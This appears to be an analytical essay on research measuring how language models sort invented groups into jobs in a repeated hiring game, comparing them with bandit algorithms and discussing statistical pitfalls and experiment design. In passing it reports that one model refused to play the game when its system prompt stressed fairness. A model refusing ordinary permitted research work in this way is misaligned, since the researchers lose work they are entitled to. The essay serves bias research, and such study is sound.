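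The game comes from research on people. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, used a version without jobs, where players chose a helper from one of the villages 40 times. In the larger of their two experiments, 502 players chose their favourite village 20 times on average, and the other three 10, 8 and 6 times. Afterwards they estimated the success rate at 84 per cent for the favourite and 52 per cent for the least-used village. Another 500 people only watched a recording of someone else's choices and results, and their estimates ranged from 89 per cent down to 54. People therefore formed a false impression from a lopsided record even when they had made none of the choices.

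Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) then added the jobs in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. Half of their 403 participants made their own hires, earning one cent per success, and the other half watched the mayor hire at random. Those who made their own hires sorted the villages into classes more strongly, and later rated the villages as more different in warmth and competence. Wu and colleagues gave models nearly the same text and used 200 of these people as their human baseline.

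### Measuring who gets which job

The main score is the stratification index, which runs from 0 to 2 bits. For each village g, it uses the share p(j, g) of that village's hires that went to job class j:

H(g) = − sum over the four classes j of p(j, g) × log₂ p(j, g)

stratification index = 2 − [average of H(g) over the villages], averaged over runs

H(g) is 0 if all of a village's hires are in one class, 1 if they are split evenly between two classes and 2 if they are spread evenly over all four. An index of 2 therefore means that each village's hires are all in one class.

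Wu and colleagues also report between-group divergence, which measures how much the villages' job distributions differ within a run. It is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between those distributions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Their third measure, the group assignment stochasticity index, uses the same distance to compare one village's jobs across runs. The index is low when a village gets the same jobs every time, which suggests that the model already associated the name with those jobs, and high when the pattern depends on what happened in the run. A learner that gave each village one class, in a new random order each run, would score 0.75, because a village would land in a different class in three out of four pairs of runs.

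None of these scores measures exploration directly. A model that hired only Tufas for all 40 jobs would explore as little as possible, but its stratification index would be about 0.05 because Tufas would work in every class.

### The scores

Random assignment scores 0.25 rather than 0 because ten or so hires rarely spread evenly over four classes by chance. People scored 0.84, the frontier models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 1.83. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* (2026) names GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the study, and reports that the models scored 65 per cent higher than people, which matches the 1.39 average.

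Newer and larger models generally sorted the unfamiliar groups into different jobs more strongly than older and smaller ones did. Wu and colleagues compared generations of Gemini, GPT and Claude, and sizes of Llama and Qwen. Newer models nevertheless do better on BBQ, a commonly used bias benchmark that tests for familiar social stereotypes with single questions.

Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. If so, the low scores of older models are not evidence of fairness or good exploration. A model that loses track of past results will pick villages erratically, and its hires will look evenly spread. GPT-3.5 showed something similar on Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandits, where it played more greedily when given a summary of the history.

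Associations with the invented names explain little of this. To test for them, Wu and colleagues gave five models each of the 20 jobs 20 times, with no history, and calculated the index over each model's 400 answers. The results ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, while random choice over 400 answers would score about 0.02. The paper mistakenly compares the results with 0.25, the random score for 40 hires, and treats them as safely below it. Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.23, and Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.19, probably had mild preferences when they answered without a chain of thought. A learner that keeps its first success would amplify such preferences, but the other models had weaker ones or none.

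### What a greedy learner would score

Up to its January 2026 version, the paper compared models with people and with random assignment, but not with UCB, Thompson sampling or a greedy learner, although the greedy learner's score is easy to calculate.

Suppose a learner treats each job class separately. It picks a village at random for the first opening in a class, tries another if that hire fails, and keeps the first village that succeeds. With a success rate of 0.9, it settles almost at once. Each of the four classes then goes to one of the four villages independently and at random, giving 4⁴ = 256 equally likely assignments. The table groups these assignments by how many classes each village holds, ignoring the few early failures and leaving out villages with no hires.

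| Classes held by each hired village | Chance | Stratification index |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9% | 2.00 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 56% | 1.67 |
| 3, 1 | 19% | 1.21 |
| 2, 2 | 14% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.00 |

The greedy learner averages 1.49, slightly above the frontier models' 1.39. The exact formula is somewhat unclear, because Wu and colleagues define the index as an average over groups, but their proof that it equals mutual information (the number of bits that a worker's village reveals about the job class) weights each group by its number of hires. With those weights, the greedy learner scores 1.32. The frontier average is between these two scores, so a simple rule with no beliefs about villages sorts villages into jobs about as much as a typical frontier model does.

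This learner is greedier than the rule defined at the start, which tries every arm once. Trying each of the four villages once in each of the four classes would take 16 of the 40 rounds and bring the index well below 1. But there is little reason to try every village. In the two-armed games that Hudja and Woods simulated, the optimal player never switched after a success. Here the first hire in a class succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so a good player that treated the classes separately would usually keep the first village too.

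Thompson sampling also sorts equal groups. Bai and colleagues simulated it on the hiring game. The supplement to *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* reports the entropy of hires over the 16 combinations of village and class, where lower entropy means more sorting. Compared with random hiring, entropy was 0.48 lower for people and 0.645 lower for Thompson sampling agents. If villages are hired about equally often, these figures convert to a stratification index of roughly 0.9 for people and roughly 1.1 for Thompson sampling. The figure for people is close to the 0.84 that Wu and colleagues report.

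The supplement also contains a longer simulated game, with about 100 openings in each class and a success rate of about 0.9 for every group. The Thompson sampling agent filled 87 to 100 of the openings in each class from a single group, a different one for each class, which gives an index of about 1.7. One example can't establish an average, but it shows that an algorithm with a strong record on bandits can come close to o3's score.

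UCB, by contrast, would keep rotating through the villages because its exploration bonus stays large over ten rounds. The next table lists the benchmarks beside the reported scores.

| Player | Stratification index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One village for every job | about 0.05 | calculated |
| UCB, run separately in each class | about 0.1 | calculated |
| Random assignment | 0.25 | Wu and colleagues |
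| People | 0.84 | Wu and colleagues |
| Thompson sampling | about 1.1 | converted from Bai and colleagues |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 | Wu and colleagues |
| First successful village kept in each class | about 1.5 | calculated |
| o3 | 1.83 | Wu and colleagues |
| One class for each village | 2 | maximum |

All of these players can expect 36 points out of 40, but the two standard bandit algorithms have very different index values, and the player that explores least has the lowest. The index is a sound measure of how unequally a learner distributes jobs, but it can't rank learners by how well they explore. The human index value doesn't show the right amount of exploration either, because people in Hudja and Woods's games explored too often, and the same habit would lower their index here.

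### Where greed falls short

Greedy learning does not explain o3's average score of 1.83, which is 0.34 higher than the greedy learner's. Over 30 runs, chance would typically move the greedy learner's average by only about 0.06. To average 1.83, a learner would need to give each village its own class in roughly half of its runs, but independent greedy choices do that in 9 per cent.

So o3's choices in one class of jobs seem to have depended on what it had done in the others. It may have tried a new village whenever a new kind of job came up, which is a form of exploration and raises the index. Or it may have inferred from a few results that each village has its own talent. Tech Brew describes a case in which a model learned that one hire had failed as a doctor, then avoided that group for doctors' jobs and hired its members as janitors. Greedy selection explains why the model looked to another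 group for doctors, but not why it treated the whole first group as suited to cleaning after one doctor failed.

This is the best evidence in the main game that a model saw a pattern in noise, but it is indirect. Bai and colleagues asked people for their impressions of the villages after the game, whereas the models only made choices in their main task. A model can give each village its own class without believing that the villages differ.

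### Temperature and chain of thought

Wu and colleagues tried many ways of reducing the sorting, including raising the temperature, and conclude that most had a limited effect. Raising the temperature would probably do little, because a greedy learner already makes its first choices at random and still ends up with sorted villages. Randomness helps only if it continues after the first successes, and if a model strongly prefers one answer by then, a moderate rise in temperature will rarely change it. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* draws a similar conclusion from two-armed problems, where more random sampling changed how the models' choices looked but not the underlying strategy.

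Reasoning had mixed effects. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 sorted the villages especially strongly, but asking a model to reason before answering often lowered the index in the variants described below. Wu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in ReAct, a common agent framework in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool, here one that made the hire. The models scored 1.11 and 1.42, respectively, so they still sorted the villages when run as agents.

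### When most hires fail

A greedy learner should sort less when successes are rare. With ten rounds in a class and a success rate of 0.9, it needs an average of 1.1 rounds to find a village to keep. At a success rate of 0.1, it spends an average of 6.5 rounds searching, and in 35 per cent of classes it never finds one.

Wu and colleagues ran this version with every success rate at 0.1, leaving out the reasoning models because of the cost. The models sorted less, but only GPT-4o without a chain of thought and Claude 4 Sonnet with one scored below random assignment. People also sorted less. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the rise in entropy corresponds to a fall in the index from about 0.9 to 0.3.

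Llama 4 Maverick is an exception. Without a chain of thought it still scored 1.23, although a run of 40 hires at this success rate contains only four successes on average, too few for a learner that sorts villages by keeping the successful ones. Presumably the model repeated its earlier choices whatever their outcome, as some models do on plain bandit tasks. With a chain of thought its score fell to 0.31, which suggests that writing out its reasoning made it respond to the failures.

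A more realistic version gave each job its own success rate, from 6 to 87 per cent, based on GPT-4o's estimates of how many people could do the work. GPT-4o's index was 0.82 without a chain of thought and 0.60 with one. That is less sorting than when every job had a 90 per cent success rate but more than when every job had a 10 per cent rate, as we would expect from a greedy agent facing a mixture of easy and hard jobs.

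### More information about each person

Employers usually know more about an applicant than their home village. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of extra information in a different scenario, where the model placed refugees in Canadian cities across four regions. The four groups were named after very small peoples from Russia and nearby regions (the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa), about whom a model is unlikely to have learned stereotypes. Each candidate was also randomly assigned an age group, an education level or both.

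Adding age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, adding education by 0.59, and adding both by 0.70. Most models came close to random assignment, but the index for Gemini and Claude stayed around 0.7. Irrelevant details had a smaller effect. Hair colour lowered the index by 0.25, the shape of a tattoo by 0.44, and both together by 0.42.

The index tracks only the ethnic groups, so these reductions don't show that the models had stopped finding patterns in noise. If a model sees a college graduate succeed in Toronto and then sends every graduate there, its index will fall, because graduates come from all four groups, but it will have replaced one unfounded rule with another. The difference between education and hair colour fits this explanation, since education is a more believable reason for someone to do well in a city. Calculating the same index for age and education would show whether the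 models did this.

The result was different when the applicants had real ethnic labels (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and the four job classes were ones that people stereotypically associate with those groups.

| Model | Chain of thought | Stratification index | Between-group divergence | Stochasticity across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
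| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 1.41 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 1.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The models sorted these groups about as strongly as the invented ones, but far more consistently from run to run. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly reproduced existing stereotypes here instead of forming new ones. The low stochasticity supports this, because random early successes would have produced a different pattern each time. As with the misleading arm names in *Semantic Bandits*, the two explanations could not have been distinguished by the stratification index alone.

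### Paying for variety

Wu and colleagues tried three appeals to fairness: asking the model to be fair, describing the city as one that values diversity, and telling the model in its system prompt that it valued equality and fairness. Each sometimes reduced the sorting, but none did so reliably. Claude 4 Sonnet refused to play when given the system prompt about equality and fairness.

A diversity bonus worked much better. The mayor now gave an extra 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of earlier hires from the same village in the same class of jobs. The first Tufa lawyer or banker earned a bonus of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. With this rule, all the models except Gemini scored below random assignment and below people who had the same bonus.

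With the bonus, sorting greatly lowers a player's score. If each class has ten openings, a player that hires from one village per class collects about 12 bonus points over the run, while one that spreads each class evenly over the villages collects about 27. Either player can also expect 36 points from successful hires, so their totals are about 48 and 63.

So the models can spread their choices when the reward favours it, which means they are not simply unable to leave a successful arm. But we can infer little from this about whether they explore in order to learn, because a learner that maximised only its immediate reward would also rotate through the villages under this rule. To test for exploration, the experimenter would have to make information valuable by including a better village to find and leaving enough rounds to benefit from finding it.

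The bonus can also lower the success rate, as it did when Wu and colleagues built a version in which each village really was suited to one class of jobs. Suppose the right village succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. After five hires from the right village, another one is worth 0.9 + 1/6 ≈ 1.07 points, while a first hire from a wrong village is worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the bonus rewards the model for making a hire that will probably fail. An employer who doesn't know whether the groups differ can't tell in advance whether the bonus will correct a mistake or cause one.

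### Does the prompt suggest that villages matter?

Someone who reads the instructions carefully might conclude that the villages are supposed to differ. The village is the only thing the player learns about an applicant, so if the villages were all alike, there would be nothing to decide. The player also reads that the villages are "ancestral" and that "jobs may require different kinds of skills", and sees four villages and four rows of jobs. A player who takes the game at face value will look for a match between villages and jobs, and the tidiest match is to give each village one row.

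Wu and colleagues also found similarly strong sorting in the refugee story and in one about assigning military conscripts from four clans to numbered camps. The camps have no obvious stereotypes, so ideas about lawyers and janitors are less likely to explain the effect. But those prompts contain similar hints. The refugee prompt describes each region as a different environment, and the military prompt gives each branch different demands. A better control would be to tell the model that the groups might be equally good at everything and see whether the sorting declines.

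The human baseline partly answers this objection. People read nearly the same text and sorted the villages much less, so the wording alone does not produce a score of 1.39. The wording could still explain the difference if models follow hints in a prompt more readily than people do. The score would then reflect how models interpret instructions, and would be weak evidence of how they learn from outcomes.

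### If no choice costs anything

A more basic objection is that every village succeeds 90 per cent of the time at every job, so every sequence of hires has zero regret. Exploring more could not have raised the models' expected score. By the usual standard for bandits, o3 and random assignment both played perfectly. Choi and colleagues found much clearer evidence of a mistake that lowers performance, in a model that kept sending questions to the far weaker of two peers.

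Agents may also behave differently when they have something at stake. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes a game in which eight agents, divided into two groups with arbitrary names, handed out points over ten rounds. Twelve models favoured their own group. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the effect of the group label shrank in all 12, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. The game tests favouritism rather than learning from outcomes, but it shows that a measured group bias can depend heavily on whether agents have a stake in the choice.

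One reply is that regret counts only the employer's losses. If a consultant never recommends Wekis as doctors, the mayor loses nothing, but the Wekis who would have made good doctors lose a great deal. Bai and colleagues argue that people's choices can likewise be sensible for each decision-maker and still harm society. This harm is a good reason to care about the stratification index, even when the learner's reasoning contains no error. Better exploration may not be the remedy, since Thompson sampling explores well by the standards of the bandit literature and would still shut most Wekis out of some jobs.

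The harm depends on how consistent the sorting is across runs, as well as on the index. If many employers each started with an empty history and invented groups, their models would sort the groups in different ways, and a Weki applicant rejected for a doctor's job by one employer might be hired as a doctor by another. With real ethnic labels, the models sorted people in nearly the same way each time, so the same applicants would lose out everywhere. A shared memory could have that effect even for a new group, because one employer's chance early results would then shape every later employer's decisions.

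The other reply is that the models did not know the villages were equal. A learner should choose a policy that does well across all the situations it might be in, and in some of those the first successful village is not the best one. This is correct, but it makes the models' play a mistake only if trying other villages would have raised the expected number of successful hires. Under the assumptions of the greedy calculation, it usually would not. A village that has just succeeded looks better than an untried one, and with about ten openings per class there are few chances to benefit from finding a slightly better village. The reply would be stronger if the models behaved the same way when the groups did differ and there were more rounds. Wu and colleagues tried unequal success rates and runs of 80 hires.

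## Chance patterns in short runs, and what larger samples would have to show

In the hiring study, a model could lower its score by making a mistake only in the runs of 80 hires with unequal success rates. Interpreting those runs requires distinguishing the number of runs, N, which determines how precisely researchers can measure an agent's behaviour, from the number of rounds in each run, T, which determines how much the agent can learn. A thousand runs of ten rounds would measure behaviour in ten-round games very precisely, but would not show whether the agent would return to a neglected arm in round 50. A single run of 10,000 rounds would show whether the agent returned that time, but researchers would need more runs to estimate how often it does.

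When an agent locks onto one arm early, error bars have to come from the differences between runs, because the rounds within a run are not independent. Suppose an agent plays ten runs of 100 rounds and locks onto an arm at the start of each, and that arm is the best one in five of the ten runs. It has chosen the best arm in 50 per cent of 1,000 rounds. If those were 1,000 independent choices, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. But the rounds within a run all follow from one early event, so there are only ten independent observations and the standard error is 16 points.

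A short horizon also makes the measures less informative. An agent choosing at random among five arms would almost never go 50 rounds without choosing the best one, so a suffix failure in a 100-round run is unlikely to result from random choice. In a 20-round run, the second half has only ten rounds, and a random agent would miss the best arm in all ten about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10).

### Why random hiring scores 0.25

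The stratification index measures how strongly a consultant steers each village into particular job classes. Random hiring still averages 0.25 because a village's ten or so hires cannot divide evenly among four classes. The most even split of ten hires, 3-3-2-2, gives an index of 0.03, while 4-3-2-1 gives 0.15 and 5-3-1-1 gives 0.31. Any unevenness lowers the entropy and so raises the index, and no village can score below 0 to offset this.

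*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of this effect. With n observations spread over K classes, the measured entropy falls short of the true entropy by about (K − 1)/(2n) on average. That figure is in natural units, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits:

expected inflation of the index ≈ (K − 1) / (2 × n × ln 2) = 3 / (2 × 10 × 0.693) = 0.22 bits

The formula leaves out some smaller terms. The exact average for ten random hires is 0.25, the same value that Wu and colleagues report for random hiring (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.29).

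Some of this inflation comes from the mix of job openings rather than the hiring. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives matching formulas for pairs of variables, such as a worker's village and job class. If the index used the actual number of openings in each class, the inflation would be 9/80 in natural units, or 0.16 bits. The index instead assumes that the four classes have equal numbers of openings, which is rarely true of a random draw of 40 jobs. This assumption adds the other 0.05 bits or so, whatever the consultant chooses.

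Bâ also connects the inflation to a standard test of independence, which can be used to estimate how high the index might get by chance in a single run. By that approximation, about one random run in 20 would have an index above 0.38, though the true cutoff is a little higher for samples this small. The average was 0.84 for people and 1.39 for the frontier models, so the sorting in the hiring game is not a by-product of small counts.

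Subtracting 0.25 from every score would still be wrong, because the correction depends on how many classes a village has a real chance of entering. A village whose workers are locked into one class has an entropy of exactly 0, with no shortfall to correct. Comparing a model with random hiring is sound, but subtracting the random score from o3's 1.83 would understate how strongly o3 sorted workers.

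### Longer runs remove chance but not lock-in

The inflation is inversely proportional to the number of hires. It falls from 0.22 bits at 40 rounds to 0.11 at 80 and 0.02 at 400, when each village has about 100 hires. A learner that keeps the first successful village in each class has an index of about 1.5 at any of these lengths, because later rounds only repeat the early pattern. Running the game for 400 rounds would therefore clearly distinguish chance sorting from lock-in.

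Showing that an agent locks in on one option would not show that the lock-in was a mistake. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) examines how standard algorithms divide their choices between two identical arms, using 20,000 simulated runs of 10,000 rounds each. UCB ended close to an even split in most runs, while Thompson sampling could end with almost any split, including runs in which it chose one arm in nearly every round.

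The cause is easiest to see when both arms always succeed. After n₁ tries of the first arm and n₂ of the second, Thompson sampling chooses the first with probability

(n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2)

When both arms always succeed, each is equally likely to be chosen first. The arm chosen first has a probability of 2/3 of being chosen again, then 3/4 if it is, and so on, so an early lead makes further choices of that arm more likely. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that every possible split is then equally likely, whatever the length of the run. In a fifth of runs, one arm gets more than 90 per cent of the rounds. If both arms always fail, the numerator of the formula is n₂ + 1 instead, so the arm chosen less often becomes the more likely choice and the split approaches one half. With a success rate of 0.9, the hiring game is much closer to the case where both arms always succeed.

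Bai and colleagues had found the same thing in their 2022 study, which simulated Thompson sampling on four groups for 40 rounds. When every group helped 90 per cent of the time, the algorithm settled on one group and rated it above the others. They separately calculated the optimal solution for a limited number of rounds and report that it is consistent with this result. When the groups helped 10, 30, 50 and 90 per cent of the time, the same algorithm went mostly to the best one. A good learner and a bad one can look alike when the groups are equal, so a test needs unequal groups to distinguish them.

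### When one group really is better

Wu and colleagues did try villages with unequal success rates. Each village was best at one class of jobs, with a success rate of 0.9, and had rates of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 in the other three. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played with and without a chain of thought, and each of these four conditions had 30 runs of 40 rounds and 30 runs of 80 rounds. The prompt for the longer game stated its length. At the end, the researchers picked one job from each class and asked, separately for each job, which village was most likely to succeed at it.

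After 40 rounds, the models named the best group 26.3 per cent of the time, the second-best 29.0, the third 21.5 and the worst 23.3. After 80 rounds, the figures were 26.2, 30.5, 24.4 and 18.9, in the same order. Random guessing would name each group 25 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that early feedback influenced the models so much that they could not adapt their exploration to a longer game.

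But 40 rounds provide little evidence. There are 16 combinations of village and job class, so a consultant who divided the hires evenly would see each one two or three times. After two hires each, the village with the best record (breaking ties at random) is truly the best only 31 per cent of the time, and after three hires each, 34 per cent. The table compares the models with three simple players, whose figures are all calculated. The third player always names the village with the best record.

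| Player | Best group named after 40 rounds | After 80 rounds | After 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Keeps the first successful village in each class | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Explores evenly and keeps perfect records | 33% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 26% | not tested |

Each of the models' averages is based on 480 answers, so its margin of error is about four percentage points either way, or somewhat more because the four answers from a run share a history. After 40 rounds, the models were six or seven points below the even explorer, which is probably a real difference but not a large one. "Barely better than chance" makes their scores sound much worse than they are, since even perfect records would give only 33 per cent. The 80-round result is stronger evidence, because doubling the rounds would have raised the even explorer's score by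 about six points, but the models named the best group no more often than before.

The reason is less clear. A player that keeps the first successful village would name the best group 28 per cent of the time, the second-best 26, the third 24 and the worst 22, and the models' answers roughly fit that pattern at both lengths. After 40 rounds they also fit guessing, so it would be hard to distinguish a model that had learned from its hires and locked in early from one that ignored its record when asked. After 80 rounds guessing fits poorly, because the models named the second-best group more often than chance predicts and the worst group less often. By then they had apparently learned something, but not which group was best. Counting how often each answer matched the village with the best record in that model's own run would help show how far the answers depended on the hires, and the researchers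 already have the data to do this.

Choosing well also made little difference to the number of successful hires. A consultant who knew the best group for every job from the start could expect 36 successes in 40 hires, and one who hired at random could expect 33. The even explorer can also expect 33 while it explores, and the player that keeps its first success can expect 33.2. So the even explorer is a useful measure of what a model could have learned from the game, but over 40 rounds it does no better than the player that keeps its first success.

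### How many tries it takes to tell two arms apart

The usual way to plan an experiment is to ask how many observations give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 per cent significance level. For two arms with success rates p₁ and p₂, each tried n times, a common approximation is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gap²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

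| Success rates | Gap | Tries needed for each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 95 |
| 0.9 and 0.75 | 0.15 | 97 |
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 0.05 | 683 |

A consultant who explored evenly would need nearly 11,000 rounds, or 683 for each of the 16 combinations of village and job class, to separate the best village from the second-best in all four job classes. Doubling the game from 40 to 80 rounds therefore could not have changed much. Even 400 rounds would give only 25 hires per combination, too few to reliably distinguish the best village from the worst.

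The common five-armed bandit with a gap of 0.2 is less extreme, but its runs are also short. Trying each arm 95 times would take 475 rounds, and a run has only 100. A player that spread those rounds evenly would try each arm 20 times, and the best arm would have the best record only 74 per cent of the time, even if the player counted perfectly.

These numbers are what a researcher needs to establish a difference. An agent can act with less certainty, and would waste most of the run if it waited for that much. Kalvit and Zeevi explain that telling two arms apart takes about 1/gap² observations, so the smallest gap a learner can detect over T rounds is roughly 1/√T. Gaps of about this size are the hardest for the learner. It can find the better arm in time if the gap is larger. If the gap is smaller, it usually can't, but it loses little reward by choosing the worse arm.

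For a class with ten openings, 1/√10 is about 0.32, far above the hiring study's gap of 0.05. A better version of the game would give each village a success rate of 0.9 in one class and 0.5 in the rest. Seventeen hires for each of the 16 combinations would take 272 rounds, so a 400-round game would leave ample time to gather the evidence. A model that still named the wrong village after that would have failed to gather useful information, since each hire from the wrong village would lower the expected number of successes by 0.4.

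### How many runs it takes to compare two agents

The same arithmetic applies to runs, except that each run supplies only one observation, namely whether the agent failed. An agent that fails 20 per cent of the time would complete ten runs without a failure in 11 per cent of experiments, and one that fails 30 per cent of the time would do so in 3 per cent. After ten runs with no failures, the 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate is 0 to 31 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 59 runs without a failure.

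This matters for the best-known result in the field. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found three suffix failures in ten runs with one GPT-4 prompt and none in ten when they added a second reminder to reason. If the reminder had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 21 per cent of the time. In their longer test, with 40 runs per prompt, the summarised history led to one failure and the raw history to five. They describe this as "fundamentally different behavior", but Fisher's exact test, the standard test for such small counts, gives p = 0.20. Other measurements from the same runs support that description better. GPT-4 gave its least-chosen arm more than twice as large a share of the rounds with the summary as with the raw history.

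Distinguishing a failure rate of 3 per cent from one of 12 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 130 runs of each prompt. At 200 rounds per run, comparing two prompts would take about 52,000 queries, slightly more than the roughly 50,000 that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used for all their work on GPT-4.

Small samples are enough when the difference is large. GPT-4 with the basic prompt failed in five of its ten runs, while UCB failed in 2 per cent of its 1,000 runs. An agent with UCB's failure rate would fail in five or more of ten runs less than once in a million experiments. These results therefore firmly support the claim that GPT-4 could lock onto the wrong arm, but the finer comparisons between prompts remain uncertain.

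Trying many prompts also makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. Suppose ten prompts each have a true failure rate of 20 per cent and each gets ten runs. There is a 68 per cent chance that at least one will show no failures and so seem better than it is. Krishnamurthy and colleagues dealt with this properly by giving their successful prompt 40 new runs, in which it failed once. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 13 per cent.

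Total reward is noisy too. UCB's median total on the five-armed problem is about three successes higher than the greedy rule's, and detecting a difference of that size would take at least 42 runs of 100 rounds with each method. In practice it would take more, because the greedy rule's total also varies with the arm it ends on.

### The hot hand, or how analysts misread streaks

People who study mistaken beliefs about chance can make such mistakes themselves. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested whether basketball players have a "hot hand", meaning that they are more likely to score after several successful shots in a row. Nearly all players and fans believed in it. The researchers found no sign of it in shooting records, and for three decades the hot hand was a textbook example of seeing patterns in noise.

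Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found an error in how the original study measured streaks. The measure was the share of shots that went in after a streak of hits, calculated separately for each player's sequence. For a player who always has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, that share averages less than one half.

Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show this if we record every toss that comes right after a head and calculate what share of them are heads.

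| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT, TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six sequences with a usable toss are equally likely, and their shares of heads average 5/12. Together they contain eight usable tosses, of which four are heads, so earlier tosses don't affect later ones. The average is too low because it weights each sequence equally, although heads are concentrated in the sequences with two usable tosses. The bias grows with the length of the streak and persists in fairly long sequences. In 100 tosses, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is about 0.35.

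A player whose hit rate stays at 50 per cent after a streak is therefore doing better than expected by chance. In the original study, the researchers had concluded that fans were misreading short sequences, but when Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the data for the bias, they found significant evidence of streaks, with large effects.

The question remained open after the correction. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2021) calculated that none of four controlled shooting experiments was large enough to detect streaks of a realistic size. In the original data, after allowing for the number of players tested, they could consistently reject randomness for only one of 26 players, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. So there is good evidence that shooting is not always random, but much larger samples would be needed to say how streaky players usually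 are, or whether fans exaggerate how streaky they are.

The same problem arises when an agent's choices are analysed run by run. If an agent picks between two arms by tossing a coin, and we calculate for each run the proportion of A choices that were followed by another A, the average over runs will be below one half, as if the agent preferred to alternate. An agent with a mild tendency to repeat its choices could therefore look random. This bias hides a real pattern, whereas the inflation of the stratification index creates a false one. Adding up the counts from all runs before dividing removes most of the bias in the repetition rate.

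Comparing the arms' average rewards in an agent's own record causes a different problem, because earlier outcomes affected how often the agent tried each arm. Kalvit and Zeevi give an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the arms are equally good on average. The standard test for a difference assumes that its statistic follows a bell curve. After 10,000 rounds, the statistic was still far from a bell curve when Thompson sampling had chosen the arms, but close to one when UCB had. A researcher who applied the test to the Thompson sampling record could find a difference between equal arms more or less often than the stated 5 per cent.

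Statisticians have corrections for some of these biases, but a simpler safeguard covers all of them. The researcher can run simulated algorithms with known behaviour on the same game, then analyse their records in the same way. If the greedy rule, Thompson sampling or a random chooser produces the supposed sign of bias as often as the language model does, it isn't a sign of bias.

### A test that could come out either way

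A study of over-commitment should be able to find that a model does not over-commit. Much of the existing work rules out that result by counting any persistent choice as a failure, even when the arms are equal or the run is too short to learn from. The following design would avoid this problem with no more resources than earlier studies have used.

- The main task has two arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so that researchers can compute the optimal policy. A second task with equal arms serves only to measure preferences for names and positions.
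- Separate runs last 25, 100 and 400 rounds, and the prompt states the length and says that the success rates never change. An optimal player explores more when more rounds remain, so its failure rate should fall as the runs get longer. The greedy rule's will stay at a quarter or more.
- The optimal policy, Thompson sampling, UCB and the greedy rule each play thousands of simulated runs of the same task. The researchers draw the payouts of both arms in advance, so that the model and the algorithms face the same luck.
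- The arms have neutral names, and the names and their order change at random from run to run.
- At least four prompts combine two wordings with a raw or a summarised history. The researchers report all of them, and give any prompt that they single out as the best a fresh set of runs.
- Every combination of prompt and length gets 100 runs.

Researchers should count suffix failures over the second half of each run. Before the first query, they should write down how far the model's failure rate may exceed the optimal player's before they call it over-commitment. Ten percentage points would be a reasonable margin. If the optimal player failed in 5 per cent of runs at some length, the threshold would be 15 per cent. With 100 runs, 23 or more failures would put the whole 95 per cent interval above the threshold, and seven or fewer would put it entirely below. The greedy rule, which fails in at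 least 26 per cent of runs, would usually produce 23 or more failures.

If the number of failures falls between eight and 22, the experiment has not settled the question. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, argues for allowing this outcome when comparing agents on benchmarks. The study replayed completed benchmarks to find out how many of the tasks would have been enough to tell which of two agents was better. Fifteen per cent of the tasks were enough on one benchmark and 90 per cent on another, but on a third even 95 per cent left too many comparisons open. Huang recommends fixing the required margin beforehand and reporting how many comparisons remain unresolved, because a method can appear accurate by deciding only the easy cases.

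With four prompts and three lengths, the design has 12 comparisons. If the model's true failure rate were exactly at the threshold in all of them, the chance that at least one would wrongly show over-commitment would be about one in four. The researchers should therefore name one comparison in advance as the main one, such as the 400-round runs with a summarised history. There is a precedent for this, since Bai and colleagues registered all their experiments on people before running them.

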